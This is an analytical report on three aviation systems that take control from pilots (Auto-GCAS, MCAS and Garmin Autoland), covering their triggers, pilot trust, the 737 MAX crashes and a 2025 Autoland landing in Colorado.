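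To decide when to act, the software has to predict both where the aircraft will hit if nothing changes and whether a pull-up started now would still clear the terrain ahead. It has to start the pull-up early enough to avoid the ground, but not so early that it interrupts a pilot who was about to pull up anyway, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

The developers used flight tests to find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery too early. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, so that the developers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. The tests identified a point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The software has to act between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would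 just clear the ground, a period called the nuisance budget.

Lyons and colleagues say that earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground instead of time. A rough calculation shows why time works better. For an F-16 in a dive, it assumes flat ground, a constant speed of 480 knots, an instant pull to 5 G, and pilots who accept a takeover up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment. The 1.5 seconds is an invented figure.

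| | 30-degree dive | 60-degree dive |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost each second before the pull-up | 405 feet | 700 feet |
| Height lost during the pull-up | 670 feet | 2,400 feet |
| Height at which pilots would start to accept a takeover | 1,280 feet | 3,450 feet |

A trigger fixed at 2,400 feet would act just in time in the steep dive. In the shallow dive, it would act more than four seconds earlier than necessary, which would probably annoy the pilot.

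Waiting also makes the trigger more accurate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dives towards the ground, one pilot has passed out. Five seconds before the last moment to pull up, none of the pilots has done so, and the software cannot identify the one who needs help. If it acts when four conscious pilots have yet to pull up, one of its five takeovers is warranted. If it can wait until only one conscious pilot has yet to pull up, half of its takeovers are warranted. A pilot's failure to act so close to the ground is good evidence that he needs help, and asking him would use up the time left to save him. Both reasons favour acting at once under the earlier rule for acting or asking.

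The developers ranked three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Preventing crashes ranks last, although it is the system's purpose. This order makes sense if pilots would otherwise switch the system off, which they can do during operations. A system that prevents slightly fewer crashes but stays on may save more pilots than a more cautious one that they disable.

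The pilot also gets some warning from the head-up display, which shows flight information in front of the pilot's eyes. Two arrow-shaped marks on the display move towards each other as a collision becomes more likely. According to Defence Blog, a military news site, the system runs in the background without any action from the pilot and has an override.

### The official count of lives saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier article from the laboratory put the count at 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The technology also moved to the F-35 in 2019.

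The laboratory adds that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths. But Lyons and colleagues describe the 98% more cautiously, as the share of past accidents that developers designed the system to prevent, so it is not a success rate measured in service.

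The count of saves is more persuasive than a questionnaire, because there is little doubt that an aircraft that pulls up just above the ground would otherwise have crashed. But the count leaves out takeovers that pilots did not need. Eleven saves could come from 11 activations or from 1,100, and pilots would feel very differently about the system in each case.

The net benefit also depends on how pilots fly with the system on. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who trusted it too much might fly more aggressively or use it as a combat tool. If some saves came from dives that pilots would not otherwise have risked, the number of saves would overstate the benefit. Comparing ground collisions per flight hour in similar squadrons with and without the system would account for this.

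### What made test pilots trust it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots first answered an online survey about their early impressions of Auto-GCAS, their experience with it, and what had made them trust or distrust it. The researchers then interviewed them for 20 minutes to an hour and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

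These pilots cared most about avoiding false alarms. They wanted a recovery to be late and aggressive, because a gentle one would have to start earlier. They also valued the reliability they had seen in testing, the marks that helped them anticipate a takeover, and a manoeuvre similar to what they would have done themselves.

In Lee and See's terms, few false alarms and reliable recoveries gave pilots reason to trust the system's performance, while the marks and the familiar pull-up helped them understand its process. An associate's process would be harder to understand. A pilot can see the ground coming and knows how to avoid it, but cannot see the software's workload estimate and may not know which task it will take.

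The test pilots became much more accepting once the developers had dealt with their concerns about interference. But the researchers interviewed them after much of the development work, so the evidence for this change depends on what the pilots remembered. The study also gives no trust scores to measure the change. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) looked at cultural and organisational influences on the test pilots' trust, and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) did the same for the engineers.

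Test pilots had unusual reasons to trust Auto-GCAS. They had seen it recover an aircraft many times in deliberate tests, whereas a squadron pilot may hear about it in a briefing and never need it. They also worked near the people who built it. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the company, the Air Force laboratory and NASA developed the system over nearly three decades. Some of the researchers who studied pilots' trust came from the same laboratory and from NASA. Their finding about false alarms is still credible because it fits other research on automation and concerns the developers' most serious problem, not a success they wanted to advertise.

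### How one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down

Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was meant to make the MAX's nose and control column behave like those of the previous 737. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

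MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift. A 737 has a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Barshi and colleagues reconstruct the flight from the official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

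1. The left sensor gave a false reading. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, puts the error at 21 degrees. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before.
2. As the nose rose for take-off, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Within seconds, other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.
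3. The crew retracted the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. This is normal after take-off, but it also armed MCAS.
4. MCAS responded to the false reading by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down.
5. The captain moved the stabiliser back with a thumb switch on his control column, which stopped MCAS. The reading was still wrong, so MCAS soon activated again.
6. After 21 activations, the captain asked the first officer to take the controls. The first officer did not trim back far enough, and the aircraft dived.

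The sensor was wrong because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Mechanics should have checked it again after installing it.

The last step shows that a pilot can respond to every takeover and still lose control if he doesn't fully reverse each one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each activation moves the stabiliser two units nose-down. If the captain moves it back two units each time, the aircraft stays in trim. If the first officer moves it back only half a unit each time, the aircraft is six units out of trim after four activations.

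The captain had in effect refused the takeover many times, but each refusal lasted only until the next activation. Under full dynamic function allocation, pilots need a stronger right to take back a task and keep it. If a copilot cancels a spot report because the "threat" is a burnt-out vehicle, the software should not send it again a few seconds later based on the same sensor.

### Why the crew could not easily work out what was happening

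Pilots could not stop MCAS by pulling back on the column, the natural response to a falling nose. On the 737, a switch beneath the cockpit floor normally cuts off the electric trim motor when a pilot moves the column in the opposite direction to the trim. This lets a pilot pull back to stop the autopilot if it trims the nose down by mistake. But MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled the switch whenever MCAS was active.

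A pilot who saw the stabiliser moving could not predict whether pulling back would help, because that depended on which system was moving it. Barshi and colleagues call this "apparent non-determinism". The engineers could still predict exactly what the aircraft would do.

The faulty sensor also made the crew busy before MCAS activated. The stick shaker kept shaking the captain's control column noisily, and the first officer had trouble finding a checklist the captain had asked for. An associate could fail in a similar way if one bad sensor both set off alarms and triggered a takeover, because the crew would have little attention left to notice that the takeover was wrong.

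The crew had three ways to stop MCAS. The thumb switch stopped it temporarily. Extending the flaps prevented it from activating, and the captain briefly had them extended again after the first activation. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out. The crew could also follow a procedure to disconnect the electric trim motor and then move the stabiliser with a hand-operated wheel.

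The Lion Air crew had never heard of MCAS. They could still have disconnected the stabiliser's motor if they had recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it should not. The continuing stall warning and the disagreement between instruments made that movement much harder to recognise.

Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about pilots' responses were incorrect once MCAS activated repeatedly, and criticised the reliance on a single sensor.

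### What a crew that had been warned could do

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing everyone on board. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the left angle-of-attack reading became wrong about ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, which set off the stick shaker. The engines stayed at take-off thrust. The crew found it increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to oppose MCAS with the control column or the electric trim.

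The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The flight-tracking company Flightradar24 quotes this finding and notes that American and French investigators took the highly unusual step of publishing separate comments.

The American NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. The French BEA (2023) agreed with the findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of how the crew performed before it activated.

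The three agencies agreed that MCAS contributed to the crash, and disagreed mainly about what else deserved attention. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew" about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. If so, knowing about the system in advance was not enough to prevent the crash. Pilots who know that a system can take control may still not recognise when it does so during a stall warning, and an override can become less effective the longer they wait.

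### How Garmin Autoland takes over

Autoland is meant for emergencies in which the pilot has collapsed and the passengers may not be able to fly. Anyone on board can activate it by pressing a clearly marked button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists three events that can also activate it automatically: a loss of cabin pressure, a long period without any action by the pilot, and unstable flight that the autopilot has had to correct for some time.

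Autoland can take over in stages. AOPA, an American pilots' association, describes a protection function that gently moves the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot keeps resisting, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot doesn't then turn off the leveling, Autoland takes over. A healthy pilot has several chances to intervene, so failing to take any of them is better evidence that something is wrong than a single steep turn.

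After a loss of pressure, the aircraft first starts an emergency descent, by default to 15,000 feet, where people can breathe more easily. If nobody has cancelled the descent by the time the aircraft reaches that altitude, Autoland activates. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* says that the system also checks for a response from the pilot before activating. According to the British notice, Autoland takes control two minutes after an automatic activation, or within ten seconds after someone presses the button.

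Autoland then sends a distress call and a radar code for emergencies, flies straight for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft, and chooses an airport. It informs the passengers through its screens and a synthetic voice, and announces over the radio "pilot incapacitation", the airport, the runway and the time left until landing. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands and brakes to a stop on the runway.

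A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot button. Otherwise, it does not return control to the pilot in flight. Autoland cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway.

In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for EASA, Franklin (2021) says that pilots should not use the system when they are fully capable of landing. The first real emergency tested this advice four years later.

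### The Colorado landing

On 20 December 2025, two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200 from Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. At about 23,000 feet the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

Garmin and the FAA confirmed that Emergency Autoland had activated on the King Air B200, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. The radio broadcasts said the pilot was incapacitated, but neither pilot was. Both stayed alert throughout and needed no medical treatment, according to Niles in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*.

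The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots had decided to leave Autoland on and monitor it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. The pilots had to keep all of Autoland's help or cancel all of it. If they had cancelled it, they would have had to fly, navigate and land the aircraft themselves while still wearing masks and trying to understand the failure.

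This takeover was unusual because the pilots accepted it by choosing not to cancel Autoland in the time it gave them. The software could not distinguish this choice from unconsciousness, so controllers handled the flight as one with nobody able to fly and closed the airport to other traffic. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, reports that one of the pilots said they could talk only on the emergency frequency while Autoland was on. A button that meant "pilots conscious, keep flying" could have left the aircraft under automatic control without the false message.

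The Air Current also explains why the pilots' decision worried some people. The FAA-approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Garmin had argued that an aircraft with an incapacitated pilot would otherwise probably crash, so Autoland did not need to be as reliable as the automatic landing systems on airliners. The lower reliability requirement made it affordable for small aircraft.

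Some invented figures show how much this assumption matters. Suppose Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. If an aircraft with an unconscious pilot would otherwise land safely only 5 times in 100, the system is a great improvement. If two healthy pilots would land safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving it on makes a crash ten times as likely. But if ice, cloud and an unexplained failure cut the pilots' chances to 98 in 100, leaving it on becomes slightly safer. The decision in Colorado depended on which of the last two cases was closer to the pilots' actual situation. They had to judge this within minutes, without reliable figures for themselves or the software.

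The manual gave the pilots little help because it describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing. Without knowing such limits, a pilot who is ready to step in may wait for the software to react to an obstacle it cannot detect. The Air Current expects that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had failed, whether or not they had the information to supervise it, which is the double bind Woods described.

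The stated reasons come from the operator, which had an interest in defending its pilots. When The Air Current wrote about the flight, the pilots had not spoken publicly and the FAA was still investigating. Some pilots who commented under Niles's article called the decision irresponsible, and others praised it. Still, two qualified pilots let the system keep control for the rest of the flight when they could have taken it back by pressing a button.

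### Comparing the three systems

| | Auto-GCAS | MCAS, as it worked in 2018 and 2019 | Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A predicted collision that only an immediate pull-up can avoid | A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, with the flaps up | A button, loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight or an inactive pilot |
| Time left to act | A second or two | Designers assumed a response within three seconds | Up to ten seconds to cancel after the button, two minutes after an automatic activation |
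| Scope | The flight path, for one pull-up | The angle of the stabiliser | The rest of the flight, including the radio and landing |
| Notice given | Two marks that move together | No message of its own | Screens, voice announcements and radio calls |
| Override | Pilot override and an off switch | Thumb switch for a short time; flaps or disconnecting the trim motor for longer | Autopilot buttons, at any time |
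| Handback | Automatic, when the danger has passed | Stopped, then activated again while the reading stayed high | Only if someone cancels it |
| Pilots' prior knowledge | Test pilots had seen it work many times | None at Lion Air; Ethiopian crew had supposedly received information | A general description in the manual; little sign of formal training |

The scope of a takeover does not explain whether pilots accepted it. MCAS did the most harm although it controlled the least, and the Colorado pilots let Autoland do nearly everything. The amount of notice does not fully explain acceptance either. Auto-GCAS gives only a brief visual cue, but its takeovers are short and pilots can see the reason for them through the windscreen.

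Whether a takeover is right for the situation matters more than whether the system announces it. Auto-GCAS acts when nearly every pilot would want a pull-up. Autoland did what the King Air pilots needed, although it was wrong about their condition. MCAS made a correction that the aircraft did not need. An announcement could not have made the crew want that correction, but it might have helped them recognise it and disconnect the motor sooner, much as clearer displays might prevent the mode confusion that airline pilots report.

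Three cases cannot show how much each difference contributed. MCAS relied on a single vulnerable sensor, gave no message, could undo the pilot's correction and was unknown to one of the crews. Fixing any one of these might have prevented a crash. Researchers could test the effects of a message and an override in a simulator by giving all crews the same false nose-down command. Some crews would get a message that names the system, some an override that lasts for the rest of the flight, some both and some neither.

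The records of the three systems are also very uneven. The Air Force counts the pilots Auto-GCAS has saved, but I have no comparable public count of pilots who found its interventions a nuisance. Investigators examined two MCAS accidents in great detail, but the aircraft's many uneventful flights received no such attention. Fatal accidents leave wreckage and official reports, but a pilot who cancels an unwanted takeover and lands normally may not report it.

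Of these systems, Autoland has the least evidence from real use. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that Garmin has equipped more than 2,500 aircraft, but that the Colorado flight remains the only recorded activation in a real emergency. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that failed in half of all emergencies would have an even chance of succeeding in its first.
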